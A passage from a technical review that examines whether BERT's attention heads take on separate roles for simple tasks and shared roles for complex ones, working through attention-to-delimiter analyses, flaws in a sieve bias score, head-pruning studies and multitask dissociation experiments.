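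The last two rows bear on another part of the claim, that complex tasks go together with redundant heads. If that were true, forcing heads to attend alike should hurt complex tasks less. Forcing this in the first ten of the twelve layers made almost no difference to any task. Extending it to the last two layers cut accuracy by 17 points on QNLI and 14 on MNLI compared with the unshared version, but only by 4 on QQP and 3 on SST-2. The two inference tasks therefore relied more on heads that attend differently, at least near the output. These models were trained under a restriction, and ordinary BERT may solve the tasks differently. Pande and colleagues attribute the loss to the last layer's special role in producing the final result. Still, the difference between tasks is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

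### Attention that does nothing

Delimiter is by far the most common label, and it may not be a role in the ordinary sense. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP. Their inputs were mostly 128 tokens long with two SEPs, so evenly spread attention would have given the two SEPs a combined 1/64. A head that gives them half its attention has a sieve bias score of 0.5 × 128 / 2 = 32, more than ten times the threshold.

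Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to SEP when its function does not apply, as head 8-10 does when there is no object to link to a verb. Their suspicion grew when they found that heads updating SEP direct more than 90% of their attention to the two SEPs. If SEP instead collected information about the whole text for other heads to pick up, SEP itself would be expected to attend broadly to the text.

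A head's weights always add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. It can only attend to something that adds very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that this is roughly what happens in BERT-base. They rewrote a head's output for token $i$ as a sum in which each token has its own term:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

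Here $b^V$ is a learned constant, and $W^O$ is the head's own block of the output matrix. The length of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ measures how much token $j$ adds, whereas most earlier studies looked only at $\alpha_{ij}$.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the model. SEP had large attention weights but short vectors, so it contributed little. The more attention SEP received, the shorter its vector $f(x)$ tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for all other tokens.

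*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, spells out why this amounts to doing nothing. A weighted sum of vectors cannot be longer than the weighted sum of their lengths:

$$\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

Suppose SEP receives 0.9 of the attention and its value vector has length 0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors have length at most 4. The head's output has length at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.58. Without SEP, it could be as long as 4. A layer adds its heads' outputs to the vector it received, so a head with a very short output barely changes the token's vector.

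The direct-object score can only cover tokens that have a direct-object partner, while the delimiter score covers every token. A head like 8-10 could therefore earn the object label from the objects and the delimiter label from everything else. It would count as a multi-role head even though it has one role and is otherwise idle. Nearly three quarters of heads are in the delimiter group, so there may be many such cases, but Pande and colleagues do not say how many heads would still have several roles without that label.

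Some attention to these tokens may be useful. The evidence that it is idle is weaker for CLS, which the classifier reads at the end, and fine-tuning may give SEP a new use. Pande and colleagues use both interpretations. They suggest that the first layer has few delimiter heads because CLS and SEP have not yet gathered information from the text, but they attribute the fall in attention to SEP after fine-tuning to its role as a way for heads to do nothing. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) concluded in their survey, *A Primer in BERTology*, that researchers did not yet understand the functions of the special tokens well.

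### Longer inputs, more labels

The sieve bias score has another problem, which could by itself produce the pattern in the claim. Pande and colleagues do not discuss it, and the calculations below are not theirs, but they follow from the paper's formula. The score is $m|I|/|S|$, where $m$ is the share of a head's attention on the set, so a head reaches 3 when that share is $3|S|/|I|$. This share falls as the input gets longer.

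| Token set | Size | 20-token input | 40-token input | 60-token input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one grammatical partner | 1 | 15% | 7.5% | 5% |
| CLS and one SEP | 2 | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| CLS and two SEPs | 3 | 45% | 22.5% | 15% |
| nearby tokens | 5 | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |

A head that always gives half its attention to the five nearest tokens would miss the local label on 20-token inputs but receive it on 60-token inputs. On inputs of 15 tokens or fewer, no head could score above 3 for a full set of five tokens, even if it gave them all its attention. Pande and colleagues describe a score of 3 as three times as much attention to tokens inside the set as to those outside it. But for a set of five nearby tokens, a score of 3 means that tokens inside the set each get, on average, 9 times as much attention as those outside it in a 20-token input, and 3.7 times as much in a 60-token input.

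Input length also limits how many roles one head can have. If two sets have no tokens in common, the shares of attention they require add up, and the total cannot exceed 100%. A head can therefore reach 3 only on sets that together cover at most a third of the input. For a token in the middle of a 20-token review, the local and delimiter roles together would need 75% + 30% = 105% of the attention. In a 60-token pair of texts, they need 25% + 15% = 40%.

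Inputs with two texts are often longer than inputs with one, so sentence-pair tasks could show more multi-role heads even if every head behaved the same way. Counting more of them on QNLI than on SST-2 by this method would therefore be weak evidence for the claim. But if SST-2 has the shortest inputs of the four tasks, its multi-role heads appeared despite a stricter test, which makes them harder to dismiss.

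All this assumes that $|I|$ counts only real tokens. Programs often pad short inputs with blank tokens so that all inputs in a batch have the same length, and BERT normally ignores this padding when it computes attention. If Pande and colleagues had padded every input to 128 tokens and counted the padding, the share needed for the local role would be 12% however many real tokens the input had. A head that spread its attention evenly over the real tokens would score 128/20 = 6.4 for every role on a 20-token input, but only 2.1 on a 60-token one. Heads would then receive more labels on short inputs, so the bias would favour SST-2 instead.

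The paper's wording suggests that the authors did not count padding. They state that an untrained head would score about 1 for every role, which would not be true if the length included tokens that receive no attention. But the block heads point the other way. Take an input with 10 tokens in one text and 30 in the other, and a head that never attends across the boundary. Each token in the short text scores 40/10 = 4, and each token in the long text scores 40/30 = 1.33. The average over all 40 tokens is exactly 2, and it is 2 however the tokens are split between the texts:

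$$\frac{1}{a+b}\left(a\cdot\frac{a+b}{a}+b\cdot\frac{a+b}{b}\right)=2$$

This value rises only to 2.15 if CLS and the two SEPs count towards the length but not towards either text. A perfect block head should therefore fail the threshold of 3, yet Pande and colleagues report block heads on all three sentence-pair tasks, and in every layer on MRPC.

Padding would resolve the contradiction, since it would raise the maximum for the same 40-token input to 6.4. It might also explain why block heads are so common in the first layer, where Clark and colleagues found heads that spread their attention very broadly. But a head that spreads its attention perfectly evenly should then also count as a delimiter head, and the first layer has almost no delimiter heads. Pande and colleagues may instead have averaged the block score differently, for example by giving each text equal weight regardless of its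 length. Their paper does not explain the block heads, but they have released their code, which should show how they averaged the score and what they counted as length.

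## Removing heads from models trained on one task

Attention patterns show which tokens a head draws from, but not whether BERT needs the head. To test this, researchers switch heads off and measure how much worse the model does on a task. They call this ablation, or pruning if they remove the heads permanently. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tried it on BERT models fine-tuned for a single task. The models could usually do without about half of their heads, and sentiment classification needed fewer heads than natural language inference. But the number of heads a task needs doesn't show how many roles each head has, and the heads that remain after pruning vary considerably between training runs.

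### One head at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, then replaced the output of each of its 144 heads with zeros, one at a time. Most removals made little difference to accuracy, and some raised it. They then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. Accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and the fall was not statistically significant in any of the twelve layers.

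BERT can lose eleven of the twelve heads in one layer as long as the other layers are intact, but this doesn't show that it could lose eleven in every layer, or 132 in total. When Michel and colleagues pruned heads across the whole model, accuracy on MNLI dropped sharply once they had removed more than about 40% of them.

MNLI has two validation sets, one from the same sources as the training data and one from other sources, so it can be used to test whether the same heads matter for different kinds of text. The effects of removing each head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5. Both sets test the same task with the same fine-tuned model, so this doesn't show that a head's importance carries over to another task or training run.

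Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads more gently, by giving every token in the input the same attention weight. A disabled head still passed on an average of the whole text but no longer gave some tokens more weight than others. On all seven tasks, disabling some heads improved the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, which involves rating how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points but lowered it by up to 0.2 points on QNLI and MNLI.

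Some of these gains are probably luck, because each is the best result out of 144 heads or twelve layers. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is about nine more correct answers. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a head chosen at random also raised the score on average, which is harder to explain as luck from picking the best result.

Kovaleva and colleagues did not count how many heads each task needs, and the gains do not follow task complexity in any obvious way. STS-B and MRPC, at opposite ends of the range, both involve comparing two sentences. But two of their findings show that a head's role and its importance are separate matters:

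- The models for STS-B and RTE both relied on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2. In the inputs that the researchers checked by hand, both heads gave high weight to words that appeared in both texts. These heads are task-shared, but as far as anyone can tell they have only one role.
- Disabling either of the two heads that seemed to follow the participants in an event did not lower accuracy on any task. A head can have a recognisable role that the task doesn't need.

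### The head importance score

Testing every combination of 144 heads is impossible, so Michel and colleagues needed a quick estimate of which heads to remove first. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. The head importance score is the average size of the loss's slope with respect to that mask:

$$I_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{dL_n}{d\xi_h}\right|=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|o_{h,n}\cdot\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial o_{h,n}}\right|$$

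Here $N$ is the number of inputs from the task, $o_{h,n}$ is the head's output on input $n$, and the loss $L_n$ measures the error in the model's prediction for that input. The second form follows from the chain rule. With it, one forward and one backward pass per input are enough to score all 144 heads.

For example, the invented head from "Maria baked two cakes" added −0.25 to a number that the other heads had brought to 0.75. With a mask $\xi$ on the head, the number is $z = 0.75 - 0.25\,\xi$, which is 0.5 with the head on ($\xi = 1$) and 0.75 with it off ($\xi = 0$). Suppose a classifier uses $z$ directly and gives the answer "positive" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If "positive" is correct, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is 0.474 with the head and 0.387 without it.

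The slope of this loss with respect to $z$ is −0.378 at $z = 0.5$. Multiplying by −0.25 gives a slope of 0.094 with respect to the mask. The score therefore estimates that removing the head would change the loss by 0.094, close to the true change of 0.087.

For a second input with the same numbers, but where "negative" is correct, the slope with respect to the mask is −0.156, so this time removing the head would increase the loss. A plain average of the two slopes is −0.031, which makes the head look almost irrelevant. The average of their absolute values is 0.125. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because it keeps slopes with opposite signs from canceling out.

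A head that mostly makes predictions worse can score as high as one that mostly improves them, so a high score shows that a head is influential but not whether it is useful. The slope also describes only a small change to one head while all the others are on. If a second head can do the same job, the score may be low even though the model needs one of the two.

Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores within each layer so that their squares add up to 1. The rescaled scores mainly compare a head with the other eleven in its layer, so a layer's best heads can score high even if the whole layer matters little.

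### How many heads each task needs

Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring, without retraining the model. They could remove about 40% of heads on MNLI, 50% on CoLA and MRPC, and 60% on SST-2 without a noticeable loss in performance.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, used the same score on nine GLUE tasks, with five training runs for each. They also scored the feed-forward networks, one per layer, and pruned them along with the heads. They kept removing the lowest-scoring parts as long as the model retained 90% of its full performance.

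In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) pruned BERT before fine-tuning it. They measured how much the attention maps of every pair of heads differed, grouped similar heads, and kept one head from each group. They formed the groups using sequences of random tokens, so they removed the same heads for every task.

The table gives the approximate number of heads remaining out of 144. The first column of numbers comes from the 2019 study, the next two from the 2020 study, and the last from the 2021 study.

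| Task | Texts | No noticeable loss, no retraining | 90% of full score, no retraining | Survived in all five runs | Loss under 5%, fine-tuned after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one | 58 | 67 | 19 | 22 |
| CoLA | one | 72 | 92 | 34 | – |
| MRPC | two | 72 | 89 | 28 | 22 |
| QQP | two | – | 78 | 23 | 22 |
| STS-B | two | – | 77 | 24 | – |
| RTE | two | – | 74 | 11 | 22 |
| QNLI | two | – | 85 | 31 | 36 |
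| MNLI | two | 86 | 95 | 40 | 36 |

Bian and colleagues treat CoLA and STS-B as outliers, possibly because their small validation sets make the scores fluctuate. The table omits the ninth GLUE task, WNLI, because Prasanna and colleagues consider its results unreliable.

SST-2 needed the fewest heads, or tied for the fewest, in all three studies, and MNLI needed the most or tied for the most. This fits the idea that simple tasks need fewer heads, if we judge simplicity by accuracy. The number of texts per input is a worse guide, since CoLA has only one but kept almost as many heads as MNLI.

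The 90% rule also makes some of these numbers hard to compare. On RTE, the full model scored 63%, and always giving the most common answer scored 53%, so pruning could continue until the model had lost about six of the ten points it had gained over guessing. CoLA's score is a correlation, and guessing gives 0, so the model could lose only a tenth of its gain. This may partly explain why the CoLA model kept many heads and the RTE model kept few.

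SST-2 and QNLI are a fairer comparison because guessing scores 51% on both and the full models scored 93% and 92%, so the rule was about equally strict. The SST-2 models kept 67 heads on average, and the QNLI models kept 85. The SST-2 models also kept fewer feed-forward networks (7.8 compared with 8.8), so extra networks didn't make up for the missing heads. The gap of 18 heads is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only five runs per task.

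Even a firm difference in the head counts would not confirm that heads have separate roles on simple tasks, because the 67 heads that SST-2 needs could have one role each or five. The counts do allow a rough check on redundancy, which should be greater on complex tasks if the claim is right. Removing heads cannot distinguish redundant heads from heads that the task never uses. But SST-2 had the most removable heads and MNLI the fewest, which is not what the claim predicts under either interpretation.

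Bian and colleagues measured redundancy more directly, by comparing the heads' attention maps. The same groups of similar heads, mostly within a layer or in neighbouring layers, appeared across eight GLUE tasks, and the pattern was much the same even when the input was random tokens. Fine-tuning on CoLA changed the distances between heads by only 0.035 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This kind of redundancy therefore seems to come from pretraining and to depend little on the task.

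Heads with similar attention maps are not always interchangeable, because each head has its own value matrix and can pass on different information from the same tokens. Bian and colleagues suggest that attention to CLS and SEP may account for much of the similarity.

### Different runs keep different heads

Prasanna and colleagues started all five runs from the same pretrained heads but used a different random seed for each. The seed sets the starting weights of the small output layer that fine-tuning adds. If certain heads were specialized for sentiment, they should survive pruning in every run.

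Prasanna and colleagues found little agreement on which heads to remove between runs with different starting weights. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when runs agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was between 0.15 and 0.32 for every task. Agreement was low because most heads have low and similar importance scores, so at each step the researchers could remove any of many heads with about equal success. A small change in the starting weights can change how these heads rank.

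More heads still survived all five runs than would be expected by chance. On SST-2, 19 did, compared with about three if each run had kept 67 heads at random. On MNLI, 40 did, compared with about 18 by chance. But each SST-2 run kept about 67 heads, so most of the heads kept in any one run were removed in at least one other.

If a head survives pruning in one SST-2 model but not in one QNLI model, it is risky to conclude that the head is specific to sentiment. The published averages imply that roughly 72 of the 144 heads would survive in only one of two such models. But with a kappa between 0.15 and 0.32, about 49 to 61 heads would survive in only one of two SST-2 models. Most of the apparent difference between the tasks could therefore come from variation between runs.

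Complex tasks can also seem to have more in common than they do because their models keep more heads. In the first version of their paper, Prasanna and colleagues noted that SST-2 had the least in common with the other tasks, apart from WNLI, and that MNLI and CoLA had the most. This is partly because the SST-2 models keep few heads and the MNLI and CoLA models keep many. The MNLI and CoLA models share 62.4 heads on average, but two random sets of the same sizes would share about 61.

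The heads that survive all five runs give a better comparison. The six sentence-pair tasks in the table share an average of 10 of these heads with one another, while random sets of the same sizes would share 4.6. SST-2 shares only 4.2 with them on average, against 3.5 by chance. These averages are not in the paper but can be calculated from its counts. If sentence-pair tasks count as complex, the averages are some of the better evidence for the prediction that complex tasks have more task-shared heads.

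There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The sentence-pair tasks have the same input format, so they may all use heads that compare two texts, however hard the comparison is. The stable heads also matter less on some tasks than their survival suggests. When Prasanna and colleagues kept only the parts that had survived every run and retrained them, accuracy was 84% on SST-2 and 76% on MNLI. The same number of parts chosen at random from the rest of the model, excluding those least likely to survive, reached 85% and 75%. The stable parts did much better than the random ones on CoLA (0.49 against 0.15), which has one text per input, and on STS-B (0.80 against 0.12), which has two.

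The heads that survived every run also did not tend to have the irregular attention maps in which researchers expect to find linguistic roles. The correlation was 0.015, and it rose only to 0.025 when Prasanna and colleagues took into account how much each token contributed as well as how much attention it received.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scores each head by how much its attention contributes to the model's final decision. On BERT, these scores were strongly correlated between datasets for similar tasks. This may be compatible with the less orderly pruning result. A few very influential heads can produce a strong correlation, whereas pruning requires a cutoff among the many low-scoring heads, where the ranking is least stable.

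### When the other heads can adapt

Most of these tests measure what a head does in a model whose other weights stay fixed. If researchers retrain the model after pruning, the remaining heads can make up for the loss. Prasanna and colleagues tried retraining the parts of BERT that pruning had removed. In most cases pruning had kept more than half the model, so they added randomly chosen parts from the kept portion to match its size. They then restored the pretrained weights and fine-tuned this "bad" model.

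| Task | Full model | "Bad" parts, not retrained | "Bad" parts, retrained | "Good" parts, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93% | 62% | 86% | 87% |
| QNLI | 92% | 63% | 77% | 89% |
| MNLI | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

On SST-2 and MNLI, retraining removed almost all of the difference between the good and bad parts. These two tasks needed the fewest and the most heads before retraining, so the ability to adapt does not seem to depend on how simple the task is. On QNLI, a clear gap remained, but the results varied a lot between runs.

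Retraining also helps explain the low numbers in the last column of the earlier table. Bian and colleagues needed only 22 heads for SST-2 and 36 for MNLI, while Michel and colleagues needed 58 and 86. The studies chose heads differently and accepted different losses in performance, so we can't attribute the whole gap to retraining. But fine-tuning after pruning clearly lets a few heads do work that would otherwise be spread over many.

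Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, found that during fine-tuning all the remaining heads compensated roughly equally for the pruned ones, rather than each important head having a particular backup. They concluded that knowing a head's role doesn't help much in deciding whether to prune it. If so, a head with several role labels need not be harder to replace than a head with one. Their conclusion is about pruning and does not show whether simple tasks keep fewer or more distinct heads.

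*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a difficulty in interpreting such experiments. We can define a head's importance with all other heads fixed, or we can let the others adapt. The first definition applies to the original model, but a head may count as unimportant just because another head can do the same job. The second shows which heads the model can do without, but retraining may change the remaining heads so much that they no longer match the original ones. Head 8-10, for example, might no longer link objects to verbs.

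The best-known study that let heads adapt, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used translation models rather than BERT. It trained the masks together with the model and added a penalty for each head that stayed on. Most of the surviving heads had recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring position, following a grammatical relation or attending to rare words. In the models trained on film subtitles, one head in the first layer attended most strongly to the rarest token in 66% of sentences that contained an uncommon one. This suggests that a model can rely mostly on specialised heads when training penalises every head it keeps. The study doesn't show whether simple and complex tasks differ in this respect, because all its models were trained to translate.

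### Later pruning work

These experiments are several years old, and much of the more recent pruning work concerns far larger language models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) still cites the 2019 study by Michel and colleagues for the finding that many heads are redundant.

A later study, *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023), calculated importance scores for the encoder heads of BART-large, a model that reads a text and generates another. BART-large's encoder is similar to BERT's. The scores again changed with the random seed, and also with the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. Some heads scored consistently high or low, so the researchers averaged the scores over several runs before choosing heads. This supports the warning about single runs, but the study did not compare simple tasks with complex ones.

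*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) proposes a reason why a head's layer matters in large language models. The vectors for different tokens become more alike in the higher layers, and so do their keys, so each query gives them nearly equal scores. The softmax then produces almost uniform weights, and the head cannot select particular tokens. Prasanna and colleagues had likewise found that BERT's most important heads on QNLI tended to be in the early and middle layers. If the same mechanism applies to BERT, a head's layer partly determines whether it survives pruning, whatever the task.

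## Removing one task's heads from a model trained on several

Li and colleagues trained a single model on several tasks to avoid comparing heads across separate training runs, then removed the heads that mattered most for each task. Performance on each task dropped more when its own top heads were removed than when another task's were, so the heads do divide their work by task to some extent. But this division depended more on how similar the tasks were than on how simple they were.

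### Scoring a pair of tasks

In the basic experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on two tasks together, so that the tasks shared all 144 heads. They scored every head's importance for each task and listed the top 30% (43 heads) for each. They removed the heads on one task's list, measured accuracy on both tasks, and repeated this with the other list. Michel and colleagues had removed the lowest-scoring heads to see what a model could do without, whereas this experiment removes the highest-scoring heads to see which task becomes less accurate.

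The dissociation score compares the two losses. Let $RP_A(H_B)$ be the accuracy on task A after removing task B's heads, divided by the accuracy on A with all heads in place. Then:

$$D_A = RP_A(H_B)-RP_A(H_A),\qquad D_B = RP_B(H_A)-RP_B(H_B),\qquad D=\frac{D_A+D_B}{2}$$

The results for AG News and QNLI show how it works.

| Heads removed | AG News accuracy | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.13% | 91.13% |
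| AG News's top 43 | 85.94% | 65.04% |
| QNLI's top 43 | 92.44% | 52.95% |

The model keeps 98.2% of its accuracy on AG News without QNLI's heads and 91.3% without AG News's own heads. The AG News score is the difference, 6.9%. On QNLI, the model keeps 71.4% of its accuracy without AG News's heads and 58.1% without QNLI's own, so the score is 13.3%. The average score for the pair is 10.1%.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In patients with brain damage, it means that one patient has lost an ability that a second has kept, while the second has lost an ability that the first has kept. A difference in only one direction is weaker evidence, because one task may be more fragile. QNLI is the more fragile task here, since it loses 26 points even when AG News's heads are removed. But fragility can't explain why AG News loses more points when its own heads are removed than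 when QNLI's are.

A positive score is unsurprising, because the researchers put heads on a task's list when that task seemed sensitive to them. Li and colleagues therefore count a separation as distinct only if the pair's average is at least 10%, a threshold they took from neuropsychology. If one task scores above 10% and the other below zero, they call the result a single dissociation.

A pair of tasks can have a high average score even when one task's score is low. QNLI and SST-2 averaged 18.1%, well over the threshold, but QNLI scored 32.9% and SST-2 only 3.3%. SST-2's performance therefore fell nearly as much without QNLI's heads as without its own. When MNLI was paired with SST-2, MNLI scored 13.8% and SST-2 scored 0.2%.

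### Seven models and a frozen encoder

Li and colleagues tested all ten pairs of the five tasks on seven models. The models were BERT-base, BERT-large, the smaller TinyBERT, two later relatives of BERT (RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3), and the early text generators GPT and GPT-2. Both tasks had positive scores in every pair on every model. The average score over the ten pairs was 13.4% for RoBERTa, 10.9% for DeBERTaV3 and about 8.8% for BERT-base. BERT-base passed 10% on four pairs, each combining a single-sentence task with a sentence-pair task.

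In a control experiment, the pretrained BERT-base was frozen and only the output layers were trained. If the separation came from pretraining, the frozen model should have shown it too. Its average score was about 2.5%, and only MNLI with AG News scored above 5%. Fine-tuning the heads raised the average by 6.3 points.

Some of that rise may have another cause. A frozen BERT usually does much worse on these tasks, so it has less accuracy to lose when heads go. But a low starting accuracy would not explain why the rise was so uneven:

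| Pair | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| AG News and SST-2 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| MNLI and QNLI | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| QNLI and SST-2 | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| QQP and AG News | 2.4% | 19.7% |

AG News and SST-2 are the two tasks with the highest accuracy, and each takes a single text as input. If simple tasks pushed heads into separate roles, training on these two should have separated their heads, but it barely changed the score. This is direct evidence against the claim, though it comes from only one pair of simple tasks, averaged over three training runs.

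The rise of 6.3 points is compatible with Pande and colleagues' finding that most roles were already in place before fine-tuning, because a head can matter more to a task without changing where it attends. Later layers and the output layer may learn to use its output more.

### Five tasks in one model

Li and colleagues also trained BERT-base on all five tasks together. The table below gives the accuracy on each task after they removed each list of 43 heads. The row for random heads shows how much accuracy the model loses when they remove 43 heads at random.

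| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.91 | 87.64 | 90.26 | 94.50 | 92.05 |
| random | 80.68 | 85.42 | 85.05 | 93.65 | 91.23 |
| MNLI's | **58.23** | 71.52 | 61.39 | 91.99 | 85.32 |
| QQP's | 62.54 | **69.43** | 60.80 | 91.54 | 85.13 |
| QNLI's | 59.29 | 70.96 | **57.50** | 91.88 | 86.35 |
| AG News's | 65.88 | 76.28 | 69.35 | **80.01** | 85.09 |
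| SST-2's | 69.50 | 77.40 | 73.96 | 86.51 | **82.45** |

In each column, accuracy is lowest (in bold) when the task's own heads are removed. Removing another task's heads also lowers accuracy far more than removing random heads. MNLI accuracy falls to 69.5% without SST-2's heads, compared with 80.7% when random heads are removed. Many of the heads that matter most for one task therefore matter for the others too.

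With more than two tasks, the dissociation score compares a task's accuracy without its own list of heads to its average accuracy when each other task's list is removed in turn. AG News scores 91.99, 91.54, 91.88 and 86.51 without each of the other four lists, an average of 90.48. It scores 80.01 without its own list. Dividing the difference of 10.47 points by the full model's accuracy of 94.50 gives a dissociation score of 11.1%.

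The same calculation gives 9.8% for QNLI, 7.2% for MNLI, 5.3% for QQP and 3.3% for SST-2. The preprint's summary row swaps the values for AG News and QNLI, apparently by mistake, since its scores for pairs of tasks average 11.07% for AG News and 9.84% for QNLI. The average over all five tasks is 7.3%, below the 10% at which a pair would count as distinct.

AG News and SST-2, both simple tasks, have the highest and lowest scores. If simple tasks used separate heads, both scores should be high.

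### Two other ways to compare the tasks

Dividing by full accuracy makes the tasks hard to compare, because guessing gets 25% right on AG News but about 50% on QNLI. It might be fairer to divide the same difference by the model's accuracy above chance. For QNLI, that is 8.9 points out of 40.3, or 22%.

A task's score also depends on how many points it loses when its own heads are removed. SST-2 loses only 9.6, so its score can't be very high. To allow for this, we can calculate the share of a task's loss that is specific to its own list of heads. AG News loses 14.5 points without its own heads and an average of 4.0 without another task's, so 72% of its loss is specific.

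Li and colleagues did not make either adjustment, but both follow from their accuracies.

| Task | Dissociation score | Share of accuracy above chance | Share of loss specific to own heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 11.1% | 15.1% | 72% |
| QNLI | 9.8% | 22.0% | 27% |
| MNLI | 7.2% | 12.0% | 24% |
| QQP | 5.3% | 12.2% | 25% |
| SST-2 | 3.3% | 7.2% | 31% |

Correcting for chance puts QNLI first but still leaves SST-2 last, so the order does not follow complexity. (QQP's place is uncertain. About 63% of its question pairs differ in meaning, and counting that as the chance level would raise its figure to 18.7%.)

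The last column supports the claim better. From highest to lowest, the order is AG News, SST-2, QNLI, QQP, MNLI, which matches the order of the tasks' accuracies. But SST-2 is only a few points above the sentence-pair tasks, and the choice of tasks may explain that. Each sentence-pair task shares the model with two others of its kind, and removing their heads hurts it almost as much as removing its own, while AG News and SST-2 each share the model with only one task of their kind. If we compare each task only with tasks of the other format, AG News still comes first with 81%, but SST-2 drops to last with 33%, behind QNLI (43%), QQP (41%) and MNLI (37%).

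AG News relies on its own heads by most measures, while SST-2 does not. One simple task that fits the claim isn't much evidence for a rule about simple tasks.

### How many top heads the tasks share

Comparing the lists is a more direct way to measure how many heads the tasks share. Two random lists of 43 heads would share about 13. In the five-task model, MNLI and QNLI shared 36, the most of any pair, and MNLI and AG News shared 25, the fewest.

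| Tasks compared | Average share of top heads in common |
|---|---|
| two sentence-pair tasks | 81% |
| AG News and SST-2 | 64% |
| one task of each format | 63% |
| expected by chance | 30% |

The result in the study that best fits the claim is that sentence-pair tasks share more of their top heads with one another than the two single-sentence tasks do, much as they shared more of the heads that survived all five of Prasanna and colleagues' pruning runs. But the study compares them with only two single-sentence tasks, topic and sentiment, which have little to do with each other. The three sentence-pair tasks all involve judging how the meanings of two texts are related. Two simple tasks with as much in common, such as sentiment in film reviews and in product reviews, might share just as many heads.

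Two tasks can also share many top heads and still have a high dissociation score. Li and colleagues point out that SST-2 shares more top heads with MNLI than with any other task, yet its dissociation score against MNLI is its second highest. Removing two lists of heads that differ by only a few can do very different damage if those few matter a lot. The tasks' lists differed most in the first and sixth layers.

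### Input format and similarity

In the experiments with two tasks on BERT-base, the average dissociation score was 3.0% for pairs with the same input format and 12.7% for pairs with different formats, which combined a simple task with a complex one. The two simple tasks, AG News and SST-2, scored 3.5% together, about as low as the three pairs of complex tasks: 2.5% for MNLI with QNLI, 2.7% for MNLI with QQP, and 3.4% for QQP with QNLI.

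A low score can mean that two tasks depend on the same heads or that neither depends much on any particular heads. Both explanations probably apply to AG News and SST-2, so their low score doesn't show that they share heads as fully as the sentence-pair tasks do. When trained with SST-2, AG News scored 94.3% with all heads, 92.3% without SST-2's heads and 89.5% without its own, a small loss in both cases.

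Li and colleagues considered task similarity as an alternative to format. They measured it in four ways, all based on models fine-tuned on one task each:

- how similar the models' vectors were for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia;
- how well a model trained on one task transferred to another;
- whether the models treated the same pairs of sentences as alike;
- how the models' sentence vectors mapped onto brain scans of five people reading short passages.

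On all four measures, more similar tasks had lower dissociation scores. However, the ten points in each comparison come from only five tasks, so they are not independent. The comparison is also somewhat circular. If two tasks change BERT in the same way, their models will produce similar vectors and will probably rely on similar heads. The correlation would then reflect that shared change without explaining why the tasks use the same heads. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measures depend on the model and that others might give different results.

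Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one task at a time and found that related tasks did not consistently share more heads than unrelated ones. Similarity between tasks may matter only when a model is trained on them together, or variation between separate runs may have hidden its effect.

### The same news in pairs

Sentence-pair tasks tend to resemble one another, so the effects of format and similarity are hard to tell apart. To separate them, Li and colleagues used AG-Pair, their two-text version of AG News. Each news item appears in it exactly twice, so the relative word frequencies are the same as in AG News.

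| First task | Second task | First task, all heads | First task, without its own heads | First task, without the second's heads | Dissociation score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | QNLI | 94.1% | 85.9% | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| AG-Pair | QNLI | 94.5% | 56.2% | 64.5% | 10.6% |
| AG News | SST-2 | 94.3% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 3.5% |
| AG-Pair | SST-2 | 94.7% | 67.7% | 71.8% | 4.1% |

The task format clearly affects how much the model depends on its heads. With QNLI as the partner task, removing AG News's own heads lowers its score by 8 points, while removing AG-Pair's own heads lowers its score by 38. This makes sense because only attention can move information from one news item to the other, whereas a topic may be recognisable from a few words with little exchange between tokens.

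But the format hardly affects the dissociation score. The score with QNLI did not fall from 10% towards 3% once both tasks had two texts, as it should have if a shared format kept tasks together. The score with SST-2 also did not rise from 3.5% towards 12.7%, as it should have if different formats drove tasks apart. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity matters more than format.

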